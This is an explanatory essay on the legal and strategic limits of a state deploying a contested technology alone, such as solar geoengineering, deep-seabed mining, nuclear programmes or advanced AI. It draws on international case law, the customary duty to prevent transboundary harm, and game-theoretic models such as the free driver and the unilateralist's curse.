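# Going ahead with a technology that other governments oppose: the legal and strategic limits of unilateral action

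## What acting alone means and which rules apply

When one government wants to use a technology and others object, no world legislature or other standing authority decides between them. The outcome depends on which rules the acting state has accepted, what it can build without help, and how far the objectors will go to stop it. Unilateral action means going ahead without the agreement of the states affected. A coalition can act unilaterally towards states outside it. So can a company, although it always works from some state's territory and under some state's law.

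Suppose a government, after several lethal heatwaves, decides to cool the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Other governments fear that their rains will fail and tell it not to. It can ignore them, and an international court can hear the dispute only if both sides have agreed to let it.

### Four technologies and who bears their effects

Solar geoengineering cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight, mainly with particles put into the stratosphere. The particles spread around the globe, so they change the climate of every country, whether or not it agreed. Spraying in only one hemisphere would push the tropical rain belt away from that cooler hemisphere and could heavily reduce rainfall there, as Josh Horton explains in SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* (2024).

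Deep-seabed mining lifts polymetallic nodules, lumps of ore that contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper, from the ocean floor. Many lie beyond any state's jurisdiction, where the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals as the common heritage of mankind and charges the International Seabed Authority (ISA) with regulating mining. The ecological damage falls mainly on the mined area and the water around it, but other states lose part of a resource in which the convention gives them a share.

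Nuclear programmes enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The same plants can supply power stations or bombs, so other governments often object before any weapon exists. Rivals and neighbours bear most of the burden because they live under the threat, though a war or a bad accident would spread fallout further.

Advanced AI includes the most capable general-purpose systems, which developers train on large clusters of specialised chips. It also includes superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The gains go first to the developer and its home state. People elsewhere may face cyberattacks, lost work or a rival's military lead, and if developers lost control of a very capable system, nothing would naturally confine the harm to one country.

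### Lawful, feasible, stoppable

In disputes of this kind, people mix up three questions that need separate answers: whether the act is lawful, whether the actor can carry it out, and whether others can stop it.

For solar geoengineering, whether a state may legally act alone, whether it is able to, and whether others could stop it are separate questions with different answers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Does international law prevent SAI deployment?* concludes that existing principles and treaties partly constrain stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI, the particle method) but are no effective barrier to a state acting alone. Yet no government could do it at scale today, because nobody has built aircraft that can carry large loads to 20 or 25 kilometres. The centre estimates that developing such a fleet would take 10 to 20 years even with strong political will, and that running it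 would cost €10–20 billion a year. Horton lists ten countries with the aerospace industry to do it, including France, India and Brazil, but thinks that arguably only the United States and China could withstand the sanctions, isolation or even military strikes that might follow. Nobody can yet test that judgement about future politics, but it shows why a government can learn little about whether it can go ahead from a gap in the law alone.

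By contrast, the UN Security Council ordered North Korea to conduct no more nuclear tests after its first, in October 2006. North Korea has since conducted five more.

### Four legal situations

Whether a state can lawfully act alone depends largely on which treaties bind it. The simplest case is a state bound by a treaty that forbids the act. If Japan or Brazil built a nuclear weapon, it would violate the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars all but five of its parties from having nuclear weapons, and the other parties could object on legal as well as political grounds.

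In other disputes, a treaty exists but the country acting alone is not a party to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States is not a party to the Convention on the Law of the Sea. *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, states that the International Seabed Authority regulates mining for the convention's parties, while the United States may license its own companies under a domestic statute. As of early July 2026, there were two active exploration licences under that statute, both held by Lockheed Martin since 1984, and no permit for commercial recovery had been issued. An executive order of April 2025 made it official policy to move faster.

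In other cases, such as solar geoengineering, no treaty may cover the subject, though general international law may still apply. Several agreements deal with air pollutants or with hostile changes to the environment, but according to the Centre for Future Generations, none covers the deliberate, non-hostile release of particles in the stratosphere. The main remaining rule is the customary duty to prevent transboundary harm, which requires a state to take appropriate measures so that activities under its control do not cause significant harm beyond its borders.

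Finally, other states may object strongly and still have no legal claim. In the 1980s the United States backed an armed rebellion against the government of Nicaragua, citing Nicaragua's military build-up as one reason. The International Court of Justice (1986), the UN's main court, declined to assess whether the build-up was excessive. It held that no rule limits the armaments of any sovereign state, except rules that the state itself has accepted.

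Advanced AI falls into both of the last two situations. No treaty limits how capable an AI system a state may build. A government that objects because it fears falling behind is in much the same position as the United States when it complained about Nicaraguan arms. A government that can point to a serious risk of physical or economic damage on its own territory has at least the start of an argument under general international law. The same project can provoke both objections. A state can also change its legal position by joining a treaty or withdrawing from one.

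### What sovereignty leaves a state free to do

All of this rests on sovereignty, the principle that each state governs its own territory and answers to no superior. The Charter of the United Nations bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members and bars them from using force against one another's territory or independence, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Sovereignty protects both the state that acts and the states that object, but it offers little protection against substances that drift across borders. A country may close the air above its land and coastal waters to foreign state aircraft, but it cannot close the air above the high seas, and particles released there will still reach it.

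The classic view is that a sovereign state may do whatever no rule forbids. It comes from a case about a collision on the high seas in August 1926 between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, in which eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey needed a rule entitling it to prosecute. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules that bind states come from their own will and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

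Lawyers turned that sentence into the *Lotus* principle that states may do whatever no rule prohibits. In the next paragraph of the judgment, which readers often overlook, the court said that the first restriction on every state is that it may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. A government that objects to a foreign laboratory or reactor therefore may not send its police to close it.

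Few people now defend the principle. Judge Bruno Simma criticized it in *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), when the International Court of Justice found that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. He agreed with most of the court's reasoning but thought it had relied on an "old, tired view" by treating an act as legal simply because no rule prohibited it. The law might merely tolerate an act or be deliberately neutral about it, he wrote, and neither is the same as permission. States also reversed the specific result of the *Lotus* case by treaty, and since the 1950s only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state has been allowed to prosecute after a collision on the high seas.

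The law-of-the-sea scholar Andrew Serdy (2026) defends the *Lotus* judgment, but he adds that the absence of a rule forbidding an act does not excuse the breach of another obligation. Releasing particles over the open ocean may break no specific rule, but if the release brings drought to another country, the duty to prevent harm still applies. Serdy also observes that states are subject to far more prohibitions than they were in 1927. For a government deciding whether to go ahead, the dispute over *Lotus* probably matters less than its intensity suggests, because on either view an objector who says the act is unlawful has to name the rule it breaks. On Simma's view, however, the government cannot claim a right to act just because no rule forbids it.

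Governments that object to the technology are equally free to act where no rule forbids it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not keep up particular trade relations longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. Refusing to sell a rival a vital component is therefore usually lawful. The exception applied in the Nicaragua case itself, because the United States' general embargo of 1985 broke a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries.

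### Treaties, custom and peremptory rules

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. A treaty banning a technology therefore does not itself bind a state that stays out, however many others ratify it. Under Article 38, however, a treaty rule can become binding on outsiders as customary international law.

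Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the test in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018). The practice must be general, meaning widespread, representative and consistent, and states must follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation rather than habit. It need not have lasted for any minimum period. A resolution of an international organisation cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it may be evidence of one.

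This test is hard to meet for a new technology because few or no states have used it, so there is little practice to examine. The first states to use it and those that object both help shape the rule. Only the conduct of states and, in some cases, international organisations counts. A company that launches particles or mines nodules therefore does not contribute to customary law, but the government that licenses it does, because administrative acts are a form of practice. Under the commission's conclusions, a failure to react over time may be evidence that states accept a practice as law, if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A state can therefore preserve its legal position by sending a diplomatic protest, even one that seems futile.

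Customary international law binds even states that never signed a treaty, except for persistent objectors. A persistent objector is a state that opposed a rule while it was still forming, and it is exempt from that rule only while it maintains its objection. It must state the objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. A government that first objects when it wants to deploy a technology, once the rule has formed, is too late to qualify.

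Peremptory rules override both treaty and custom, and states cannot agree to set them aside. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)* describes the 23 conclusions the commission adopted on these rules in 2022, along with a non-exhaustive list of examples. The list includes bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture, but no ban on a technology as such. At present, these rules limit what a state may do to people with a technology, and whether an objector may start a war over it, more than they limit the decision to develop it.

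### Courts and the Security Council

Even a clear breach may never come before a judge, because the International Court of Justice can settle a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. A handbook for governments from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs and its partners describes three ways to accept it: a special agreement for a single case, as France and Turkey made over the *Lotus*; a treaty that sends disputes to the court; or a standing declaration that accepts jurisdiction in advance towards other states that have made one.

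Karsu (2026) reported in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* that Iceland had become the 75th state with a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. That is well under half of the UN's 193 members. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a current entry in the official register, the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. The declarations of France and the United States have lapsed or ended, and China and Russia do not appear. Of the ten countries that Horton considers technically able to carry out solar geoengineering, five have accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction and five have not. Many acceptances also carry exceptions. Greece excludes disputes over defensive military action, and Bulgaria excludes all disputes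 about the law of the sea, which would include those over seabed mining.

The General Assembly, where every state has a vote, can generally only recommend what states should do. The Security Council has far greater powers on paper, because the United Nations Charter requires all members to carry out its decisions. Once the Council determines that a situation threatens the peace, it can order states to cut trade, transport and communications with a country, and authorise force if that is not enough. The usual protection for a state's domestic affairs does not block these measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council could apply the term to a geoengineering fleet or an AI project without waiting for a treaty. In 2004 the Council came close to legislating when it required every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private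 hands.

These decisions need nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States). A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto such measures against itself or a state it protects. All five are on Horton's list of countries able to deploy solar geoengineering, and all five have nuclear weapons. The United States and China also lead in advanced AI. The Council can in principle order almost any other country to stop, but not the permanent members, which include most of the governments best able to go ahead alone.

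## Why one government may go ahead when most would not

If the Security Council cannot stop a permanent member, much depends on whether that member wants to go ahead. A government may have reasons to use a technology even when most others would rather nobody did. It may want more of the technology's effects than the others do, it may judge the dangers to be smaller, or it may fear that a rival will get there first. These reasons call for different remedies. Better evidence might change the mind of a government that has misjudged a danger, but not of one that understands the danger and expects other countries to bear it.

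### The state that wants the most cooling

Cutting greenhouse-gas emissions is expensive for the country that does it, but the benefit spreads across the world, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Economists call this free riding. Solar geoengineering creates nearly the opposite problem. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, pointed out that it is so cheap that one frightened country might do it alone, and that the country wanting the most geoengineering could then set the temperature for everyone. He called that country the free driver. Its effect on other countries is an externality, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision.

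In his model, every nation has a preferred amount of cooling and is worse off the further the actual amount is from it, in either direction. Any nation can add cooling at no cost, but none can remove what another has added. Nations that want more cooling therefore keep adding it until the total reaches the amount preferred by the nation that wants the most.

Suppose three states want 0, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees of cooling, and the state that wants 1.5 gets its way. Let each state's loss be the square of the gap between what it wants and what it gets, so that doubling the gap quadruples the loss. At 1.5 degrees the losses are 2.25, 1 and 0, or 3.25 in total. The lowest possible total is about 1.17, at the average of the three wishes, about 0.67 degrees. With no cooling at all the total is 2.5, which is less than 3.25, so as a group these three states would have been better off if nobody had invented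 the technology.

That last result depends on how much the states' preferences differ. If they had wanted 1, 1.2 and 1.5 degrees of cooling, their losses would have totalled 0.34 under the free driver's choice and 4.69 with no cooling. Weitzman notes that the world might be better off with the free driver's choice than with no cooling.

Weitzman proposes a voting rule under which raising the level of cooling takes three-quarters of the votes and lowering it takes only a quarter. He assumes that losses rise in proportion to the distance from the preferred temperature, rather than to its square, and suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", that a degree too much cooling hurts three times as much as a degree too little. A little more cooling is then worthwhile only if the people who want it outnumber those who do not by more than three to one. He proves that voting under this rule can reach the level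 at which more cooling stops being worthwhile. He imagines an assembly in which countries have votes in proportion to population, with an executive that can penalise those who ignore the result.

With equal populations, the three states in the example would get no cooling under the three-quarters rule, because only two of them want any. A simple majority would give them 0.5 degrees. Neither vote produces the average, because votes show which side people are on but not how strongly they feel. The three-quarters rule also depends on the judgement that too much cooling is a worse mistake than too little, though Weitzman concedes that the reverse could hold in some scenarios.

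Weitzman admits that he has no good explanation for why the free driver would join an assembly that takes away its control of the global temperature. He does think the assembly has one advantage over climate negotiations, which is that states would not first have to agree on who pays.

### When others can undo the cooling

The free driver's power depends on nobody being able to remove the cooling. In *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) asked what would happen if somebody could, an idea they call counter-geoengineering. A country might use either of two methods, neither of which exists yet. It could release a warming agent, such as a short-lived greenhouse gas, to offset the cooling, or it could remove the particles from the stratosphere, for instance by making them clump together and fall out.

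In one game-theoretic model, State A would gain from cooling and State B would lose. A first decides whether to spray, and B then decides whether to counteract. B would rather cancel the cooling than live with it, but both would rather A had never sprayed than pay for an intervention that is then cancelled. A expects that B would counteract, leaving A worse off than if it had not sprayed, so A does not spray. B's ability to counteract therefore gives it a veto, even though it never has to use it.

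The veto works only if A believes the threat. According to Parker and colleagues, counteracting the cooling would have to cost B little compared with the damage it expected from the cooling, and the side effects on health and the environment would have to be tolerable. The warming agent should also not outlast the particles it is meant to offset. Sulphur hexafluoride, a very strong greenhouse gas, stays in the atmosphere for more than 3,000 years, so a threat to release it would resemble a doomsday device. Even a usable method could make matters worse. One country could block cooling that nearly all the others wanted, or demand concessions for allowing it, and two states that misread each other's resolve could keep escalating after they had begun.

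*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) models two countries that act at the same time and must pay for any cooling or warming they produce. In one illustrative example, the first country wants 2.8 degrees of cooling and the second wants 1.2. If only cooling is possible, the first produces about 1.9 degrees and the second does nothing. If the second can also warm the climate, the first produces 2.4 degrees of cooling and the second cancels 0.8, leaving 1.6. Both are then worse off, because the first pays more for less cooling and the second spends more on warming than the reduction in cooling is worth to it. Yet neither would gain by stopping alone.

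The prospect of such a clash can lead the free driver to negotiate. If counter-geoengineering is not available, the free driver in this model never accepts a moratorium, because it already gets what it wants. If it is available, the two countries may agree to cool jointly at a compromise level or, if they disagree strongly enough, to a moratorium. Heyen and colleagues find that if climate damage is severe, a moratorium can leave the two countries worse off than if the free driver had acted alone.

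In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested the game in a laboratory, with real money and no mention of the climate. Six teams of two people paid to raise a shared total. Two teams earned most if the total was 2, two if it was 6 and two if it was 10. When teams could only add, the total averaged 9.8, almost exactly the 10 that the free driver prefers, and the group earned 82% of the most it could have earned.

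When teams could also subtract, the average total fell to 5.97, close to the best total of 6, but earnings dropped to 34% of the maximum, half of what theory predicted. Teams working against each other accounted for only part of the loss. The rest came from failing to guess what the others would do: the total was exactly 6 in just 4.4% of cases, and zero or below in about 23%. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to these incentives as Weitzman expected, but unlike governments, its teams had no trade, allies or armed forces to put at risk.

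### The most optimistic of many

Weitzman's free driver judges its own interests correctly and gets the climate it wants at other people's expense. But a harmful act can also happen when every government wants what is best for the world and one of them misjudges what that is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe twenty nations that can each cool the planet. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, so the planet cools. They call this tendency the unilateralist's curse.

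Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and each government able to carry it out has a probability p of wrongly concluding the opposite. If n governments judge independently, the probability that all of them refrain is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten governments each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. With twenty governments, it is about 88%. The unilateralist's curse is worst for mildly harmful acts, because more governments will mistake them for good ones.

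The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If ten governments all rely on the same climate models, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and in the extreme case the risk falls back to 10%. The formula also assumes that any one government can act, that each relies on its own estimate, and that the act has the same value whoever carries it out. The least realistic assumption is that all the governments care only about the common good. A selfish government can misjudge the danger too, but correcting its estimate may not stop it from acting.

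Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which governments in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They could start by sharing their data and arguments. If they still disagree, a government that is alone in favour should treat that as a sign that it may be wrong, and require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, which measures the benefit in units of the typical error, the sensible threshold is zero for a lone decision-maker, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

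Governments could also "comply in action, defy in thought", following the group's decision while keeping their own opinions. A majority vote does well in the model because the outcome depends on the middle estimate rather than the most optimistic one. But states that thought a technology was a bad idea may never have developed it, so a vote among only those able to use it will probably lean towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether everyone affected should have a vote.

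Vetoes can block good acts by the same arithmetic. If ten governments can each veto a beneficial project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse and cite Security Council vetoes as examples. Requiring unanimous consent therefore leads to too few useful acts instead of too many harmful ones. Weitzman's three-quarters rule falls between a majority and unanimity, which makes sense if doing too much is the worse error but doing nothing is also harmful.

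One can also object that many advances in history began with someone who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. Neither reply shows that governments today act alone too often, which has to be judged separately for each technology.

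### Going ahead for fear of coming second

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, the bomb was no less dangerous, but he now thought Germany would probably build one, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

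An invented example shows how such a belief can lead two states, A and B, into an outcome neither wants. Each can hold back or go ahead with a dangerous technology. A state that goes ahead alone gains an advantage worth 3, and its rival loses 5 by falling behind. If both go ahead, neither gains an advantage. An accident would hurt both states, so one project also brings each an expected harm of 4, and two hurried projects bring each an expected harm of 6. In each cell, A's result comes first.

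| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −9, −1 |
| **A goes ahead** | −1, −9 | −6, −6 |

A should do whatever it expects B to do. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets −9 by holding back and −6 by going ahead. So there are two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither side gains by changing course alone: both hold back, or both go ahead. Which one they reach depends on trust. If A thinks that B will go ahead with probability q, holding back gives A −9q on average and going ahead gives it −1 − 5q. Going ahead is better once q exceeds 1/4, so A may start a project that it would rather not have, even if it thinks B will probably hold back.

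The equilibrium in which neither government goes ahead disappears if just one of them becomes more confident of winning. If A thinks the advantage is worth 5 instead of 3, it expects to gain by going ahead alone, and it goes ahead whatever B does. B then does best to follow, even if it still values the advantage at 3. The same happens if A underestimates the harm from a single project.

Fear of the technology encourages restraint, but only up to a point. If two projects brought a harm of 10 instead of 6, each state would hold back even if its rival went ahead, because staying out would leave it at −9 and joining would leave it at −10. But suppose one project brought a harm of 100 and a second raised it only to 102. A state would then need to be about 97% sure that its rival was going ahead before it joined. Once that sure, it would still join, because most of the danger would exist anyway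 and staying out would add the disadvantage of falling behind.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In its model, deploying faster raises the chance of a ruinous failure that hits both competitors, and the winner takes nearly everything. Both deploy too early, even if each fully accounts for its own ruin, because neither counts the equal loss to the other. The paper favours sharing the prize and making developers liable for unsafe deployment. In the table above, if the loss from falling behind were 1 instead of 5, a state would do better to hold back even against a rival that went ahead.

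The pressure on a government to hurry depends largely on whether the winner would take nearly everything. It is severe if a short lead can become permanent, but weaker if rivals can copy an AI system within months, because coming second then does little harm. Nobody can know this in advance, so governments have to act on what they believe and on what they think their rivals believe.

### Which explanation fits which technology

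Deep-seabed mining fits the free-driver model badly, because a state that mines does not set the amount of mining for everyone and most of the ecological damage stays near the site. The unilateralist's curse fits somewhat better, because the damage is uncertain and any of several states could be too optimistic and license a company, though such a state probably wants metals and revenue more than the common good. There may also be a mild race for the best sites, but any such race has been slow. The American exploration licences of the 1980s had still not led to commercial mining by mid-2026, which may be due to cost as much as restraint.

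The race best explains why states build nuclear weapons. A bomb gives its owner an advantage over particular rivals, and a neighbour's programme is a strong reason to start one. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, although others could have built them. If going ahead were always the better choice, more states would have them. The version of the race with two equilibria fits this record better. It also explains why inspections are useful, since they can lower a state's estimate of the chance that its neighbour is secretly building a bomb.

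Advanced AI combines a race with the unilateralist's curse. As in the curse, several developers can act, they disagree about the danger, and a serious failure might be impossible to undo. But they also compete, so a pessimist may join in once an optimist has started, whereas in the curse a pessimist refrains. The free-driver model applies in a limited way. The developer most willing to take risks may set the level of danger for everyone, but the most capable systems are expensive, so few developers are in a position to do that.

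Weitzman built his model for solar geoengineering, and it fits the physics because the cooling reaches everyone and nobody can yet remove it. He credits the economist Thomas Schelling with first explaining, in 1996, how the low cost of geoengineering reverses the usual climate problem. But governments have been more restrained than the model predicts. Thirty years after Schelling's explanation, no government has the aircraft for geoengineering at scale, and *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) still treats deployment as a future event. If acting alone cost as little and had as few consequences as the model assumes, any capable state that wanted even a little cooling would already have produced it.

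Horton argues in an article for SRM360 that the benefits of cooling would be uncertain, take years to appear and go to the whole world, while sanctions or military strikes would hit the deploying state at once. Secrecy or speed would not help much. Parker and colleagues observe that no single flight would detectably change the climate and that the effect would build up only over months or years, which would give objectors time to bargain or retaliate. For these reasons Horton thinks a powerful country would be more likely to look for partners than to go alone. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, expect the likelihood of large-scale deployment to depend strongly on how far the United States and China agree about it.

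The restraint so far is weaker evidence than it seems that no country will act alone. Weitzman was writing about a future in which some countries feel under siege from the climate, and perhaps no country able to cool the planet feels that way yet. *The Geoengineering Put* argues that the temptation to act alone will grow as warming gets worse. It adds that a credible threat by one vulnerable country to do so may lead others to organise a joint deployment first, which could give that country much of the cooling it wants.

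## Whether international law forbids it when no treaty does

Where no treaty forbids a technology, a government that objects to it must rely mainly on the customary duty to prevent transboundary harm. That duty developed from disputes over fumes, sea mines and river water, and no court has yet applied it to solar geoengineering or advanced AI.

### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted into the American state of Washington and damaged crops and forests. Canada accepted liability, and the two governments sent the dispute to an arbitral tribunal. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.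 Canada was responsible for the smelter even though a private company owned it. The tribunal let the plant stay open but set limits on its emissions that varied with the weather.

The *Corfu Channel* case applied the principle outside pollution. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible for failing to warn of them. Albania watched the channel so closely, the court reasoned, that it must have known they were there. The court said that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, cites the judgment to show that the duty extends beyond environmental law.

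Both rulings came after the damage. From 1978 to 2001, the International Law Commission worked out what a state owes its neighbours before a lawful but dangerous activity causes any damage. The result was its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The 19 articles are written as a treaty, but states have never adopted them as one, so they bind states only where they reflect customary international law.

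In *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, Pemmaraju (2023), who led the final years of the International Law Commission's work on the articles, recalls long arguments over how strict the duty to prevent harm should be. Developing countries did not want to be responsible for plants that foreign companies controlled, such as Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal. The commission settled on due diligence, a standard under which a state that takes all the care the law requires commits no breach, even if harm follows.

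In 2010 the International Court of Justice applied these ideas in *Pulp Mills*. Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river it shares with Argentina without first going through the joint commission that the two countries had set up by treaty. The court held that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and negotiate but not its duty to prevent pollution. It also held that general international law, and not just the treaty, requires an environmental impact assessment if an industrial project may do significant harm across a border. Argentina got a declaration of the breach, but the mill that had been running since 2007 stayed open.

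Two advisory opinions then extended the duty from neighbours to the whole planet. In 2024, at the request of small island states, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied the law-of-the-sea version of the duty to greenhouse gases that harm the ocean. It called the required diligence stringent and said that states cannot wait for scientific certainty. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice confirmed that the customary duty binds every state and protects the climate system. Shrivastava (2025), in *The ICJ's Caution Regarding Precaution*, points out that the court never mentioned geoengineering, although many states had raised it. The court did say that states should use technologies that "pose further risks" with "prudence and caution".

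### What the duty requires

A state that plans a hazardous activity must first assess how the activity could harm other countries. It must also make sure that nobody, public or private, starts the activity without its authorisation. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected and give them the assessment. Under the 2001 articles, it then waits up to six months for their replies before deciding whether to go ahead. It must consult them in good faith about ways to prevent or reduce the harm. If it goes ahead, it must monitor the activity for as long as it lasts.

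These steps differ in legal force. The International Court of Justice treats assessment as a duty under customary law, along with notification and consultation once an assessment has confirmed a risk. The six-month wait appears only in the articles. States must also take more care when the danger is greater and when they have more resources, so the United States or China would have to do more than a poor country with few scientists.

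None of these steps gives the affected states a general veto. The *Lac Lanoux* arbitration of 1957 concerned a French plan to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees through a power station and return the same amount to the river before it reached Spain. Spain argued that France needed its consent. The tribunal held that France had to negotiate in good faith and take Spain's interests seriously, but could then build without Spain's agreement.

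Article 9 of the 2001 articles adopts the same solution. If consultations fail, the state planning the activity can decide whether to proceed, but it must take the other states' interests into account. An earlier draft from the International Law Commission let that state continue "at its own risk". Objectors can gain time. If the planning state never notified them, they can demand consultations and ask it to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. If a dispute lasts more than six months, any party can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, whose findings are not binding.

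International law doesn't give a country a veto over its neighbour's activities, because that would let one country run another's economy. But a government that may take a risk over a neighbour's objection is still not free to cause the harm. Most of the disagreement about solar geoengineering is over how these two principles fit together, because a government might follow every procedural step and still expect some countries to lose rain.

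### A stratospheric deployment put to the test

A government might plan to release a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from its own airfields to protect its people from extreme heat. The duty applies if there is a foreseeable risk of significant harm abroad, meaning harm that is more than detectable but not necessarily serious. Changes in rainfall could damage farming in other countries, and sulphate particles could thin the ozone layer. If the spraying suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise quickly. The government could hardly claim that these risks were unforeseeable, because it would have been warned about them.

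A government that planned to spray would have to assess the effects for the whole world, notify nearly every other government and consult those that replied. If it sprayed in secret or without an assessment, it would almost certainly break the law, even if the effects on the weather were good. It is harder to say whether a government would break the law if it met these duties openly, considered the objections and still sprayed.

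Sulyok gives three readings of the duty in that case. On the strictest reading, nobody may deploy the technology while significant harm to other states remains possible. On the second, deployment is lawful if it meets certain safeguards. The commission's 2021 guidelines on protecting the atmosphere support this reading, since they call for prudence, full disclosure and an impact assessment rather than a ban. On the weakest, the law covers only side effects, which the state must try to limit. Sulyok rejects this reading and finds strong arguments for treating deployment as unlawful. One is based on the court's Bosnia genocide judgment, which held that a state cannot satisfy a duty to prevent something in which it actively took part.

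The second reading seems to fit the case law best. The strictest one would also forbid greenhouse-gas emissions, since they harm other states too, but the International Court of Justice said in 2025 that the wrongful act was the failure to meet the duties that govern emissions, not the emissions themselves. It would be odd to judge an attempt to cool the planet more harshly than the emissions that prompted it. The 2001 articles also let states weigh an activity's benefits against its dangers, so the spraying government could point to the heat deaths it expected to prevent, including those abroad. Its argument would be much weaker if it knew that a particular country would lose its harvests and had done nothing about it.

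An objector might also invoke the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) of 1977, which followed the American attempt to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War. Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Governance*, count 78 parties, including China and the United States. ENMOD bars them from using environmental modification against one another for military or other hostile purposes if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The cooling in this example would easily meet that threshold. But the treaty expressly does not hinder peaceful uses, and a government that sprays to protect its people from heat has no hostile purpose, even if it knows that others will suffer.

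ENMOD would therefore prohibit a state from steering a drought towards an enemy, but not from causing one by accident or indifference. According to Ruddigkeit and colleagues, some lawyers would confine the treaty to armed conflict, while others want to widen the meaning of "hostile use". A wider meaning would help only objecting states that are parties to the treaty, since it protects no others.

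Other treaties cover some of the side effects. The 198 parties to the ozone convention must take measures against activities likely to cause harm by modifying the ozone layer. In 2010 the parties to the biodiversity convention invited governments not to allow geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. That decision is not binding, and the United States never ratified the convention.

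A coalition also could not escape the customary duty by signing a treaty that permits the spraying. Sulyok observes that the duty would still protect states that did not join the treaty.

### What precaution adds

Precaution is the principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, refers to "cost-effective measures". International courts now treat precaution as part of due diligence, so a state may not ignore plausible signs of danger just because the science is unsettled. The courts have not said what a state must do when both acting and not acting are dangerous.

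Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and co-authors argue that precaution requires governments not to develop solar geoengineering at all. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises their argument. Precaution normally means holding an activity back until evidence shows that the risk is acceptable. Only full-scale use of solar geoengineering could supply that evidence, and by then people would be living with the consequences. The argument would therefore rule out deployment, outdoor experiments and development of the technology, but not ordinary climate research.

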